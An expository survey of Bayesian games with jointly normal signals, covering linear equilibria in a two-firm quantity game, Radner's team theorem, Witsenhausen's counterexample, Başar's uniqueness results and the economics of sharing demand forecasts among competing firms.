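# Gaussian Information in Bayesian Games: Correlated Private Signals and Linear Equilibria

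## Signals, beliefs and linear responses

A Bayesian game models a situation in which several players act while each holds information that the others lack. For example, a firm sets its output after seeing its own sales forecast but not its rival's. The players' payoffs depend on an uncertain quantity called the state, written θ. Before acting, each player i observes a signal, s_i. The joint probability distribution of the state and all the signals is called the information structure.

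Information is Gaussian when the state and the signals are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them has a bell-shaped normal distribution. Their means, variances and covariances then describe the whole distribution. If payoffs are also quadratic in the actions and the state, the game is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG). Such a game typically has an equilibrium in which each player's action is a constant plus a weighted sum of that player's own signals, and a few lines of algebra give the weights. In *Quadratic Games*, Lambert, Martini and Ostrovsky (2018) mention applications to competition between firms, macroeconomic information, networks, organisations and political leadership, and trace the linear rules to Roy Radner's 1962 theorem on teams.

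### Two firms and an uncertain market

Suppose two firms make the same product and must each choose an output for the coming season without knowing how strong demand will be. Each commissions its own forecast, then commits to a quantity before learning anything about the other's forecast or plans. Firm 1 wants to produce more if demand is strong, but less if firm 2 produces a lot. Firm 2's output depends on its own forecast and on its guess about firm 1, whose output depends in turn on a guess about firm 2.

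Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, gives the example of two competing firms, each unsure of the other's costs and finances and of how much the other knows about its own. Player 1 has an expectation about player 2's payoffs, another about player 2's expectation, and so on without end. Economists now call these higher-order expectations. This regress held up the theory for some time.

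Harsanyi avoided this problem by imagining a lottery held before play begins. The lottery draws everything the players are uncertain about from a joint distribution that they all know, and each player then learns only one part of the result, called the player's "type". In the example, the type is the forecast. Nobody has to write down the infinite list of expectations, because they all follow from this distribution by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The approach requires assuming that everyone's beliefs come from one distribution, and Harsanyi treated separately the games in which they don't.

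When players' types are correlated, a player's own type can be evidence about the other's. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information* gives a numerical example. Two players each have one of two types. Three of the four possible pairs have probability one third each, and the fourth never occurs. Player 1 observes only her own type. If it is the first, she thinks player 2's two types are equally likely, and if it is the second, she is certain of player 2's type.

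A player's strategy in a Bayesian game is a rule that assigns an action to every signal the player might receive. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy gives the best action for every signal, given the other players' strategies. To find an equilibrium for the two firms, we need to know what a firm's forecast implies about demand and about the rival's forecast, and how the firm's best output depends on both.

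### Conditional means of normal variables

For an arbitrary distribution the first two steps can be laborious. For jointly normal variables one formula does both. Let θ have mean μ and let the signal s have mean m. Then

E[θ|s] = μ + Cov(θ, s) Var(s)⁻¹ (s − m),

where E[θ|s] is the average value of θ over all the cases in which the signal takes the value s. A player with several signals uses the same formula with s as a list of numbers, Var(s) as the matrix of their variances and covariances, and the exponent −1 as the matrix inverse. With one signal it is a division, and the slope has the name κ (kappa): κ = Cov(s, θ)/Var(s).

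The covariance of the remainder θ − κs with s is Cov(θ, s) − κVar(s), which is zero by the choice of κ. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent (this is false of random variables in general), so learning s does not change the distribution of the remainder, and its mean stays at μ − κm. Adding back κs, which the player now knows, gives the formula. The variance left in θ after the player sees s is also the same for every value of s, so a surprising forecast moves the firm's estimate further than an unsurprising one but leaves the firm equally sure of it.

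Most applications model the signal as the truth plus an error, s = θ + noise. Then Cov(s, θ) is just Var(θ), and κ is the share of the signal's variance that comes from the state. Xavier Vives's textbook chapter *Aggregation of Information in Simple Market Mechanisms* gives the estimate equivalently as a weighted average of the prior mean and the signal. The signal's weight is its precision (one divided by the variance of its noise) divided by the sum of that precision and the prior's precision. If state and noise both have variance 1, a firm whose forecast is two units above normal should expect demand one unit above normal.

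The same formula, with firm j's signal in place of θ, gives the second estimate. Its slope, λ (lambda), equals Cov(s_i, s_j)/Var(s_i) and is the change in firm i's estimate of firm j's signal when its own signal rises by one unit. If the errors in the two forecasts are independent, the signals share only θ, so a firm's best estimate of its rival's forecast is its best estimate of demand, and λ = κ. If the forecasters share some of their errors, perhaps because both rely on the same consumer survey, λ is larger than κ.

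So each firm is uncertain about both demand and what its rival saw. *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games* (Miyashita, 2026) distinguishes these as fundamental and strategic uncertainty. The two can change separately. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) considers changes that make players' signals more alike while leaving each signal, taken alone, exactly as informative as before. When all players care about one common state, such a change affects strategic uncertainty but not fundamental uncertainty.

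A drawback of assuming normality in markets is that the model allows negative prices and quantities, since a normal variable can take any value. Vives notes that suitable parameters keep the probability of this low. He also points to distributions that have a bounded range and linear conditional means, and the derivation of a linear equilibrium uses only that linearity.

### Quadratic payoffs and linear best responses

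Let a_1 and a_2 be the two firms' outputs, suppose production costs nothing, and let the market price be 3θ − a_1 − a_2. Firm 1's profit is a_1(3θ − a_1 − a_2). It knows neither θ nor a_2, so it maximises the expected profit

a_1(3E_1[θ] − a_1 − E_1[a_2]),

where E_1 means the expectation given firm 1's signal. As a function of a_1 this is an upside-down parabola, with its peak at

a_1 = 1.5E_1[θ] − 0.5E_1[a_2].

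The 3 in the price only sets the units of demand, so that θ is the output each firm would choose if both knew demand perfectly.

The general form with two players is

a_i = (1 − r)E_i[θ] + rE_i[a_j].

The interaction coefficient r is the change in a player's best action when the other player's expected action rises by one unit. In the output game r is −0.5, so the firms' actions are strategic substitutes, meaning each firm wants to produce less when the other produces more. If r is positive, the actions are strategic complements and players want to move together, as two firms might when choosing how much to invest in technologies that work better in combination. Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp (2012), in *Information Choice Technologies*, obtain the same form for a large population in which each player's loss is the squared distance between its action and a target equal to (1 − r) times the state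 plus r times the average action. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, use a separate weight on the state and add a constant. As long as r is below 1, setting that weight to 1 − r and dropping the constant amounts to choosing the units and origin of θ.

This works because the unknown quantities affect the firm's choice only through terms in which they are multiplied by its own action, so the firm can replace each of them with its expected value. A firm that is nearly certain about demand and one that is very unsure choose the same output if their estimates agree. The payoff may also contain terms that involve only the other player's action and the state, including their squares and product. These terms change how well off the player is, sometimes greatly, but not its best action.

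### The example in full

We measure θ and the actions as deviations from their means, so both have mean zero. This loses no generality, because restoring μ only adds μ to each firm's action, so the average action is the same under every information structure. We also set Var(θ) = 1. Each firm's signal is s_i = θ + ε_i, where the noise ε_i has variance v and is independent of θ. The two noise terms have correlation ρ. The forecasters' errors are independent when ρ = 0 and identical when ρ = 1, in which case the two signals coincide and the forecast is in effect public, meaning that both firms see it and know that both see it.

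The variances and covariances come first. Var(s_i) = 1 + v, Cov(s_i, θ) = 1 and Cov(s_1, s_2) = 1 + ρv, so

κ = 1/(1 + v) and λ = (1 + ρv)/(1 + v).

The correlation ρ enters λ and does not enter κ.

Now guess that firm j uses a linear rule, a_j = b·s_j, with b still unknown. Firm i expects firm j's signal to be λs_i, so it expects the action bλs_i. It expects the state to be κs_i. Its best response is therefore

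a_i = (1 − r)κs_i + rbλs_i = [(1 − r)κ + rλb]s_i.

The best answer to a linear rule is itself linear, so firm i could not do better with some curved or stepped rule. For the two firms to be in equilibrium with the same rule, the number in brackets has to equal b:

b = (1 − r)κ + rλb, which gives b = (1 − r)κ/(1 − rλ).

Economists call this step matching coefficients. Letting the firms use different coefficients would not add any linear equilibria when rλ lies strictly between −1 and 1, because the conditions b_1 = (1 − r)κ + rλb_2 and b_2 = (1 − r)κ + rλb_1 then imply that b_1 = b_2. The formula involves division by zero only when rλ = 1, and in that case no linear equilibrium exists unless r = 1.

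Vives takes the same steps for a market with a continuum of firms and independent errors, and Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, does so for two players with independent noise. With v = 1, so that κ = 0.5 throughout, the numbers are these:

| ρ | λ | Variance left in θ | Variance left in the rival's signal | b at r = 0.5 | b at r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.500 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
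| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.400 | 0.545 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Each firm knows the same amount about demand in every row of the table, but its response to its own forecast changes. From the top row to the bottom, that response rises by half under complements and falls by a sixth under substitutes.

### Why correlation pulls in opposite directions

If firm 1's forecast is 2, its estimate of θ is 1 whatever the correlation ρ between the two firms' forecast errors. Its estimate of firm 2's forecast rises with ρ, from 1 when the errors are independent to 1.5 when ρ is 0.5 and 2 when the errors are identical.

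The first case is complements, with r = 0.5, where firm 1 wants its action to be close to firm 2's. If the errors are independent, firm 1 expects part of its high reading to be its own forecaster's error, which firm 2 will not have seen. It therefore expects firm 2 to choose 0.333, and it chooses 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.333 = 0.667. If the errors are identical, firm 2 has the same high reading, so firm 1 expects it to choose 1 and also chooses 1. Firm 1's estimate of demand is the same in both cases, and its action is higher in the second only because it expects a higher action from firm 2.

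With r = −0.5, each firm produces less when it expects the other to produce more. Under independent errors, firm 1 expects firm 2 to produce 0.6, so it produces 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. Under identical errors, it expects firm 2 to produce 1, so it produces 1.

The two columns of the table are equal at ρ = 1. Both firms then know that they hold the same forecast and will act alike, so the best-response equation becomes a = (1 − r)κs + ra. The r cancels, and each firm plays its estimate of the state, κs. Private errors make a firm's action respond less to its signal than its estimate does under complements, and more under substitutes.

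The formula for b also contains Harsanyi's regress. Firm i's estimate of θ is κs_i. Its estimate of firm j's estimate of θ is κλs_i, its estimate of firm j's estimate of firm i's estimate of θ is κλ²s_i, and each further step multiplies by λ again. Expanding the fraction, for rλ between −1 and 1, gives

b = (1 − r)κ(1 + rλ + r²λ² + …),

in which the successive terms are the weights on expectations of successively higher order. Under complements every term is positive and grows with λ. Under substitutes the signs alternate, and the total falls as λ rises.

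The terms also shrink geometrically, and in the two-firm game at r = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the tenth correction is already below one ten-thousandth of the first term. Remote levels of belief can matter much more in other games. Liang presents Ariel Rubinstein's email game, in which two players' computers exchange automatic confirmations, each with a small chance of getting lost. In the equilibrium Liang derives, both players choose the safe action however many confirmations get through, because a doubt remains at some remote level of "I know that you know".

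The correlation between signals also affects how much actions vary. The variance of a firm's output is b²(1 + v). As ρ rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, this variance rises from 0.222 to 0.320 to 0.500 at r = 0.5, and falls from 0.720 to 0.595 to 0.500 at r = −0.5. The correlation between a firm's action and the state stays at about 0.71 throughout. Bergemann and Morris prove the general result for a large population: if the correlation between an action and the state is held fixed, a higher correlation between players' actions raises the variance of each action under complements and lowers it under substitutes.

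The intuition does not hold in every coordination game. Basak and colleagues give a counterexample in which two depositors each choose whether to leave their money in a bank or run. Staying is best if the bank is strong and running is best if it is weak, whatever the other depositor does; in the middle case, the best choice depends on what the other does. Each depositor receives a good, middling or bad signal. Basak and colleagues then shift probability between pairs of signals in a way that raises the correlation but makes a depositor with a middling signal think it less likely that the other saw a middling or bad one. A run that was an equilibrium before may no longer be one, even though running is the kind of action that people want to take together. In the two-firm game, by contrast, a firm's choice depends only on the mean of its rival's signal, and λ relates that mean to the firm's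 own signal in the same proportion at every value.

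## Teams and the first linear equilibria, 1955–1985

Matching coefficients showed that the two firms have a linear equilibrium, but not that it is their only equilibrium. Some pair of nonlinear rules might also be best responses to each other. The first theorem to rule this out concerned teams, which are groups whose members share a goal but have different information. Jacob Marschak formulated the team problem in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), and Radner solved the quadratic case in *Team Decision Problems* (1962).

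### Radner's theorem

A company with two regional offices is a team if each office sees only its own sales figures and both want the company to do well. Suppose the offices choose a_1 and a_2 to minimise the expected value of

L = ½a_1² + ½a_2² − ra_1a_2 − (1 − r)θ(a_1 + a_2).

Office 1 knows only s_1. Its best response is the same as a firm's in the two-firm game. So when both offices use that game's linear rule, with b = (1 − r)κ/(1 − rλ), neither can do better by changing its own rule.

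The company as a whole might still do better if both changed. For example, two colleagues who want to have lunch together may both go to the worse of two cafés, and neither gains by switching alone. Radner's theorem gives conditions under which this cannot happen to a team. The signals must be static, meaning that nobody's action affects what anybody observes. The loss must be quadratic and strictly convex in the actions, so that its graph curves upwards in every direction. L satisfies this when r lies between −1 and 1. Under these conditions, a set of rules that no single member can improve is the best set for the team, and only one such set exists. If the state and the signals are also jointly normal, the rules are linear.

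The proof starts from rules that no member can improve alone and adds tδ_i(s_i) to every member's action at once, where δ_i is any function of that member's signal and t sets the size of the change. The signals don't depend on the rules, so the expected loss is a quadratic function of t. The linear term is the sum of the effects of a small change by each member alone, and each effect is zero because no member can improve alone. In the two-office case, the coefficient of t² is the expected value of ½δ_1² + ½δ_2² − rδ_1δ_2, which is positive. Any joint change therefore raises the loss.

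Normality matters only for the last step, which is to find the rules. Matching coefficients gives one linear equation for each unknown. As Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, explain in their restatement of the theorem, the matrix of these equations is positive definite, which guarantees exactly one solution. For the two offices the equations are

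(1 + v)b_1 − r(1 + ρv)b_2 = 1 − r

and the same with b_1 and b_2 exchanged. With v = 1, ρ = 0 and r = 0.5 they give b_1 = b_2 = 0.333, as in the two-firm game. Radner's theorem adds that no other rule, however complicated, gives the team as low a loss.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Control engineers had another reason to expect linear rules. A single controller's best rule is linear when it steers a linear system over many periods with quadratic costs, normal disturbances and perfect memory. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed, using a problem with only two decisions, that the best rules need not be linear when several controllers act in turn on different information.

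The state θ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Member 1 observes θ exactly and chooses a_1. Member 2 does not observe θ. It observes s_2 = a_1 + ε, where the noise ε is normal with variance 1, and chooses a_2. Both members want to minimise the expected value of

k²(a_1 − θ)² + (a_2 − a_1)².

The team's loss increases with the distance between member 1's action a_1 and θ, at a rate set by k, and with the distance between member 2's action and a_1. The losses are quadratic and the random variables are normal, as Radner's theorem requires. But member 2's signal depends on a_1, so the signals are not static.

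The standard benchmark has σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If member 1 sets a_1 = θ, it incurs no penalty, and member 2's best estimate of a_1 has an expected squared error of 25/26, or 0.962. If member 1 always sets a_1 = 0, member 2 estimates a_1 without error, but the expected penalty for member 1's departures from θ is 0.04 × 25 = 1. The best linear rules a_1 = bθ have b = 0.042 or b = 0.958, and both give an expected total loss of 0.960, only slightly below the 0.962 from setting a_1 = θ.

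Witsenhausen considered a rule with two levels, in which member 1 chooses 5 if θ is positive and −5 if it is negative. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 almost never makes 5 look like −5, so member 2 nearly always knows a_1. The expected cost falls to 0.404, and nearly all of this remaining cost comes from moving a_1 away from θ. Changing the levels to ±3.99 lowers the cost to 0.365.

Researchers have since used computers to look for better rules. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, treated member 1 as an encoder and member 2 as a decoder, improved the two in turn, and reached a cost of 0.16692462. Tseng and Tang found a rule with a still lower cost in 2017. Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, made their search about thirty times faster.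 The search alternates between adjusting each action slightly and replacing an action with one that the rule prescribes for a nearby observation. The replacements let the rule jump from one level to another.

| Member 1's rule (σ = 5, k = 0.2) | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| a_1 = θ | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule | 0.960 |
| Two levels, ±5 | 0.404 |
| Two levels, ±3.99 | 0.365 |
| Numerical rule of Kron and colleagues | 0.167 |

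Nonlinear rules can also beat the best linear rule at parameter values other than the benchmark's. *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Başar, 2008) reports that for k² = 0.1 and σ² = 10, the best linear rule costs 0.900 and a rule that adds a jump at zero costs 0.520. For k² = 0.01 and σ² = 80, the costs are 0.792 and 0.331. For suitable sequences of k and σ, the ratio of the best linear rule's cost to that of a rounding rule grows without limit.

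Rounding works because member 1's action also carries a message. Başar describes this as the dual role of control, since an action both moves the system and affects what later decision makers can learn. A linear rule can strengthen or weaken the message only by scaling a_1. Rounding to a few widely spaced values makes the message easy to read and adds a moderate amount to the team's loss.

Neither member can improve on the linear rules in this problem alone, which is still the equilibrium condition. If member 2 uses a linear rule, member 1's problem is quadratic and has a linear solution. If member 1 uses a linear rule, a_1 and s_2 are jointly normal, so member 2's best estimate is linear. With b = 0.958 the two rules are best responses to each other, but their expected loss is nearly six times that of the best rules known. Radner's proof fails at its first step because a change in member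 1's rule alters member 2's signal, so the expected loss is no longer a quadratic function of t.

Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, calculated a lower bound on member 2's expected error for each amount of expected movement away from θ. The bound holds whatever rules the members use. Together with good rounding rules, such bounds determine the optimal cost to within a constant factor for every k and σ.

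Researchers long lacked the exact range of k and σ for which linear rules are optimal. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found it. If σ is at most one half, the linear rule is best for every k. For larger σ it is best exactly when k is at least

(2 − q)√(1 − q²),

where q is the number between 0 and 1 that solves σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. At σ = 5 this threshold is about 1.98, far above the benchmark's 0.2. A unit of squared movement by member 1 must therefore cost nearly four times as much as a unit of squared error by member 2 before linear rules become optimal.

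Lu and Li also proved that below the threshold the optimal rule is not a "tame" function, because the ratio of a_1 to θ keeps oscillating however extreme θ becomes. Tame functions include all those defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. A tame rule may still come very close to the optimal cost.

### When linear rules are optimal again

Four years after Witsenhausen's paper, Ho and Chu found a condition under which teams whose members act in sequence have linear optimal rules. The condition, which they call partially nested information, is that whenever member j's action affects what member i observes, i also knows everything j knew.

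Suppose member 2 observes both s_1 and a_1 + θ + ε. Because the members agree on their rules in advance, member 2 can work out a_1 from s_1 and subtract it, leaving θ + ε, which does not depend on anyone's action. Repeating this subtraction along the chain of members turns the problem into a static one with equivalent information, and Radner's theorem then gives a unique linear optimum. The subtraction itself does not require normal variables or quadratic costs, but each member must follow a deterministic rule, because nobody can work out a randomised action from the signal behind it.

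A single controller with perfect memory meets the condition automatically, which explains why the older problem had a linear solution. Two controllers of coupled systems also meet it if each learns the other's observations one period late and an action takes at least one period to affect the other system. A chain of command meets it if each subordinate knows what its superiors knew, even if subordinates at the same level never talk. Witsenhausen's problem violates the condition because member 2 does not observe θ. If it did, both members would choose θ and the cost would be zero.

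Linear rules can also be optimal without the condition. Başar keeps Witsenhausen's information but changes the loss to ka_1² + (a_2 − θ)², so member 1 is penalized for sending a strong message and member 2 tries to estimate θ. The best rules are then linear. The proof uses a limit from information theory. A noisy channel can carry only so much information at a given signal strength, which limits how well member 2 can estimate θ, and linear rules reach that limit. Unlike Witsenhausen's loss, this one contains no product of a_1 and a_2.

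Conflict between the members can also restore linearity. If member 1 maximises (a_2 − a_1)² − k(a_1 − θ)² and member 2 minimises it, the game has a unique equilibrium in linear rules for every positive k. Member 1 gains when member 2 fails to match a_1, so it has no reason to make its action easy to infer.

### Players with different goals

Most economic problems lie between the extremes of a team and a game of pure conflict. In 1974, Başar and Ho used Radner's theorem to find linear equilibria for a class of two-player games in which each player chooses a single number. Başar's *Equilibrium Solutions in Two-Person Quadratic Decision Problems with Static Information Structures* (1975) replaced Radner's proof with a method that covers players with any number of actions and unrelated goals. Clarke and other economists studying oligopoly later used his theorem.

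For single-number actions the best responses are

a_1 = w_1E_1[θ] + r_1E_1[a_2] and a_2 = w_2E_2[θ] + r_2E_2[a_1],

where w_i is the weight that player i puts on the state, and the interaction coefficients r_1 and r_2 may differ. Substituting the expression for a_2 into that for a_1 leaves an equation in player 1's rule alone:

a_1 = w_1E_1[θ] + r_1w_2E_1[E_2[θ]] + r_1r_2E_1[E_2[a_1]].

On the right-hand side, player 2 responds to player 1's rule, and player 1 responds to that response. An equilibrium is a rule that these two steps leave unchanged.

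Let the distance between two rules for player 1 be the root mean square difference between the actions they prescribe. Averaging cannot increase this distance, so player 2's expectations of the two rules are no farther apart than the rules themselves. The same holds when player 1 forms an expectation of those expectations. A round trip therefore multiplies the distance by at most |r_1r_2|. If |r_1r_2| is below 1, the round trip is a contraction, so by Banach's contraction theorem it leaves exactly one rule unchanged, and repeated round trips from any starting rule converge to that rule.

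In the two-firm game with r = −0.5, independent errors and v = 1, suppose firm 1 starts by ignoring its forecast, so its coefficient is zero. Firm 2's best coefficient is then 0.75. Firm 1 responds with 0.563, firm 2 with 0.609 and firm 1 with 0.598, which is close to the equilibrium value of 0.6.

The condition |r_1r_2| < 1 depends only on payoffs and guarantees a unique equilibrium for every information structure with finite variances, whether or not the variables are normal. If they are normal, applying the two firms' best responses in turn to a linear rule gives another linear rule, so the limit of repeating this is also linear. Başar's theorem therefore rules out nonlinear equilibria in the two-firm game, which matching coefficients could not do.

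The guarantee cannot extend to a product of exactly 1. If r_1 = r_2 = −1 and both firms see the same forecast, each wants total output to be twice their shared estimate of θ, so any division of that total between them is an equilibrium. For a particular information structure, though, the condition can be much stricter than necessary. For example, the formula for b still gives an equilibrium when r = −1.5 and λ = 0.5.

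To find the linear rule itself, write λ_i for the slope of player i's estimate of the other's signal. Then

b_1 = (w_1κ_1 + r_1w_2λ_1κ_2)/(1 − r_1r_2λ_1λ_2).

The product λ_1λ_2 is the squared correlation between the two signals, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose firm 1's forecast has an error variance of 1 and firm 2's has 3, the errors are independent, and r = −0.5. Firm 1's coefficient is then 0.677 and firm 2's is 0.290. Firm 1 responds more strongly to its forecast than it would against an equally informed rival, because it expects firm 2 to react less to demand.

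When signals and actions have several components, the coefficients become matrices. Let B_1 hold the weights that player 1 puts on its signals, let R_1 and R_2 replace r_1 and r_2, and let Λ_1 and Λ_2 replace λ_1 and λ_2. Başar's equation for the linear rule is

B_1 − R_1R_2B_1Λ_2Λ_1 = F_1,

where F_1 collects the terms that come from the players' estimates of the state. This is a system of ordinary linear equations in the entries of B_1. He proved that the eigenvalues of Λ_2Λ_1 are real and lie between 0 and 1, as a squared correlation does, and that the system has one solution under his uniqueness condition.

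That condition now requires that multiplying by at least one of R_1R_2 and R_2R_1 shortens every vector. The order can matter. In an example with one action for player 1 and two for player 2, the multiplication scales a vector's squared length by up to 0.25 in one order and up to 2.5 in the other, so the condition holds.

Başar also showed that when each player's action is a single number, a game is equivalent to a team if r_1 and r_2 have the same sign. The two competing firms therefore behave exactly like the two offices that minimise L, even though L is not their joint loss and each firm cares only about its own profit. If r_1 and r_2 have opposite signs, the game is equivalent to a game of pure conflict.

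### More players and repeated moves

Three years later Başar (1978), in *Decentralized Multicriteria Optimization of Linear Stochastic Systems*, weakened the two-player condition. It is enough that every eigenvalue of R_1R_2 is below 1 in absolute value. Measuring a player's actions in different units, or in different combinations, leaves the game unchanged but alters how much R_1R_2 stretches a vector. When the eigenvalues meet the condition, some such change makes the round trip of best responses a contraction. The order of multiplication no longer matters, and for a team the condition coincides with Radner's convexity requirement.

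With more than two players, no player can eliminate all the others' rules by substitution, so Başar treated all M rules as one list and had all players respond at once. Taking expectations still cannot increase distances, so the map from these rules to the best responses is a contraction if, with suitable units for each player, the matrix of interaction coefficients shortens every vector. The equilibrium is then unique, and it is linear if the variables are normal.

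This condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose M firms sell into the market of the two-firm example, so that r = −0.5 between any two of them. The condition requires 0.5(M − 1) to be below 1, which holds for two firms but fails for three. Yet the firms' best responses are those of a team with a strictly convex loss, so Radner's theorem gives a unique linear equilibrium for any M. The uniqueness conditions economists have developed since 2016 build on this kind of convexity.

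Başar also considered players who act repeatedly and learn each other's observations one period late. Under suitable conditions on payoffs, the equilibrium is again unique and linear. If the players also see each other's past actions, the equilibrium is no longer unique, even though the actions seem to carry no information beyond the observations they were based on.

His example has two periods. Player 2 acts only in the first, and player 1 acts in both. In equilibrium, player 1 can predict player 2's action from player 2's observation, so player 1 can add to its own second action any multiple p of the difference between the observed and predicted actions. That difference is zero when both players follow their rules. But if player 2 deviated, player 1's second action would change, so player 2's best action depends on p. Player 2's coefficient on its own signal is −0.130 with p = 0 and −0.210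 with p = 1. Each p above −8/23 gives a different equilibrium. A team has no such problem, because the extra information cannot lower its best attainable loss.

### Decision makers with different probability models

All these results assume that the players agree on the joint distribution of the state and the signals. Başar's *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models* (1985) dropped that assumption. Two members of a team may then share the same loss but disagree about its expected value, so the team has to be analysed as a game.

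If the two firms choose their rules simultaneously and both models are normal, there is still an equilibrium in linear rules, with each firm computing κ and λ from its own model. Suppose v = 1 and r = 0.5, and firm 1 thinks the forecast errors are independent while firm 2 thinks their correlation is 0.5. Firm 1 then uses a coefficient of 0.345 and firm 2 uses 0.379. Both lie between 0.333, the coefficient if both firms thought the errors were independent, and 0.400, the coefficient if both thought the correlation was 0.5.

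Uniqueness now depends on beliefs as well as payoffs. An expectation under one model can enlarge a distance measured under the other, so |r_1r_2| < 1 no longer guarantees a contraction. Başar's condition requires, among other things, that each player consider its own signal at least as variable as the other player does. This requirement is unnecessary if players consider only linear rules from the start. If its members' models differ enough, even a team may have no stable equilibrium, meaning one that alternating best responses reach from any starting point. In Başar's example with scalar actions, disagreement only about the correlation between the signals never rules out a stable equilibrium.

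The order of moves makes a larger difference. Suppose player 1, the leader, commits to an announced rule, and player 2 then chooses a best response. A team with a common model reaches the same optimum whether its members move together or in sequence. If the players' models differ, however, the leader's best rule is generically nonlinear, even though the payoffs are quadratic and both models are normal. Here "generically" means that a linear rule is optimal only if the parameters satisfy an additional equation.

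The nonlinearity comes from the way the leader influences the follower. When the leader changes its action at one value of s_1, the follower's response shifts in proportion to how likely the follower thinks that value is. The leader weighs its own direct loss by how likely it thinks the value is itself. The ratio between these two weights matters for the leader's choice, and if the leader thinks s_1 has variance V_1 while the follower thinks it has variance V_2, the ratio is

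√(V_1/V_2) exp(−½s_1²(1/V_2 − 1/V_1)).

If V_2 is smaller than V_1, this ratio falls towards zero as s_1 becomes extreme. The follower considers such signals nearly impossible, so the leader's actions there hardly affect the follower's response, and the leader can ignore this influence at extreme signals but not at moderate ones. The leader therefore responds to its signal at different rates near the centre and far from it, and Başar's successive approximations to the rule contain terms of the form s_1 exp(−½Vs_1²), where V is a positive constant. A disagreement about the variance of the follower's signal also makes the rule nonlinear. If the players agree on the variance of each signal and disagree only about how the signals are correlated with each other or with the state, the ratio is 1 everywhere and, under a condition on the payoffs, the leader's rule is linear.

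## Firms with private information about demand, 1982–1996

The two firms have so far kept their forecasts private. If they exchanged them, perhaps through a trade association, each would know more about demand. In the early 1980s economists began to ask whether firms would gain from such an exchange if they continued to compete.

Novshek and Sonnenschein (1982), in *Fulfilled Expectations Cournot Duopoly with Information Acquisition and Release*, studied two firms that compete by choosing quantities (Cournot competition). They found that the firms are indifferent between sharing all their private information and sharing none. They assumed that a firm's signal is its best estimate of both demand and the rival's signal, so κ and λ both equal 1.

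Xavier Vives pointed out the difficulty in a 1982 working paper, and Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, built on the point. Since κ = 1/(1 + v), assuming κ = 1 means assuming that the noise variance v is zero. Both firms then already know θ exactly, so they gain nothing by exchanging signals. With noisy signals, a firm that sees a high forecast should expect its rival's to be less extreme, which the assumption rules out.

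### Clarke's duopoly

Clarke kept the noise and computed the expectations exactly for normal variables. Let the market price, net of a constant unit cost, be θ − a_1 − a_2. (The earlier example had 3θ, so outputs are now a third as large.) Firm i's best output is

a_i = ½E_i[θ] − ½E_i[a_j].

The forecasters' errors are independent, which makes λ equal to κ. The earlier formula for b, with r = −0.5 and divided by three, then gives an output of κs_i/(2 + κ). This is the firm's estimate of demand, κs_i, multiplied by

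B = 1/(2 + κ).

If the price falls by β for each unit sold, B becomes 1/(β(2 + κ)). Başar's theorem guarantees that no other equilibrium exists.

After pooling, the firms hold the same estimate and B is 1/3, however accurate the forecasts are. Firms therefore respond more strongly to private estimates than to pooled ones, as in the earlier example.

The best-response equation implies that a firm's output equals the price it expects, so its expected profit is the square of its output. Averaged over all signals, this is the square of mean output plus the variance of output. Mean output is the same under every information structure, so average profit differs only through the variance. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, drew the general conclusion that firms prefer whichever arrangement makes their output vary more.

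Set Var(θ) to 1 again and leave out the constant part of profit that comes from average demand. A firm's estimate κs_i has variance κ, so its expected profit with private forecasts is

κ/(2 + κ)².

If the firms pool their forecasts, the average has noise variance v/2, the weight on it is K = 2κ/(1 + κ), and each firm's expected profit is K/9. With κ = 0.5, expected profit is 0.074 with pooled forecasts and 0.080 with private ones. Changing the demand slope or the variance of demand multiplies both profits by the same factor.

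Pooling forecasts lowers profit at every intermediate level of accuracy. Profit is higher with private forecasts exactly when 9(1 + κ) exceeds 2(2 + κ)², which simplifies to (1 − κ)(1 + 2κ) > 0. The two profits are equal only if the forecasts are perfect or worthless.

### Why better information lowers profits

Kirby divides the effect of pooling on a firm's profit into three parts, which the example can illustrate in turn. First, firm 1 alone obtains a forecast as accurate as the pooled one, so its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.667 while the errors stay independent. Its profit rises from 0.080 to 0.112. Second, firm 2 obtains an equally accurate forecast of its own, and firm 1's profit falls to 0.094. Third, the errors become identical, as they are when both firms read the same pooled figure. Each firm then knows that its rival will expand whenever it does, so it responds less to good news,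 and firm 1's profit falls to 0.074. Kirby found that the first part is positive and the other two are negative for all values of the parameters.

Clarke showed that pooling forecasts never benefits both firms, even when one forecast is more accurate than the other. If firm 1's weight is 0.5 and firm 2's is 0.1, pooling raises firm 2's profit from 0.014 to 0.058 but lowers firm 1's from 0.116 to 0.058. The worse-informed firm could try to pay for the other's forecast, but both can gain only if pooling raises their joint profits, which requires one firm to have a weight above 0.96 and the other above 0.57. With three or more firms, pooling never raises joint profits.

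Consumers gain from pooling because output follows demand more closely. In the example with κ = 0.5, the surplus from responding to demand divides as follows.

| Arrangement | Industry profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts, firms compete | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.280 |
| Pooled forecasts, firms compete | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.296 |
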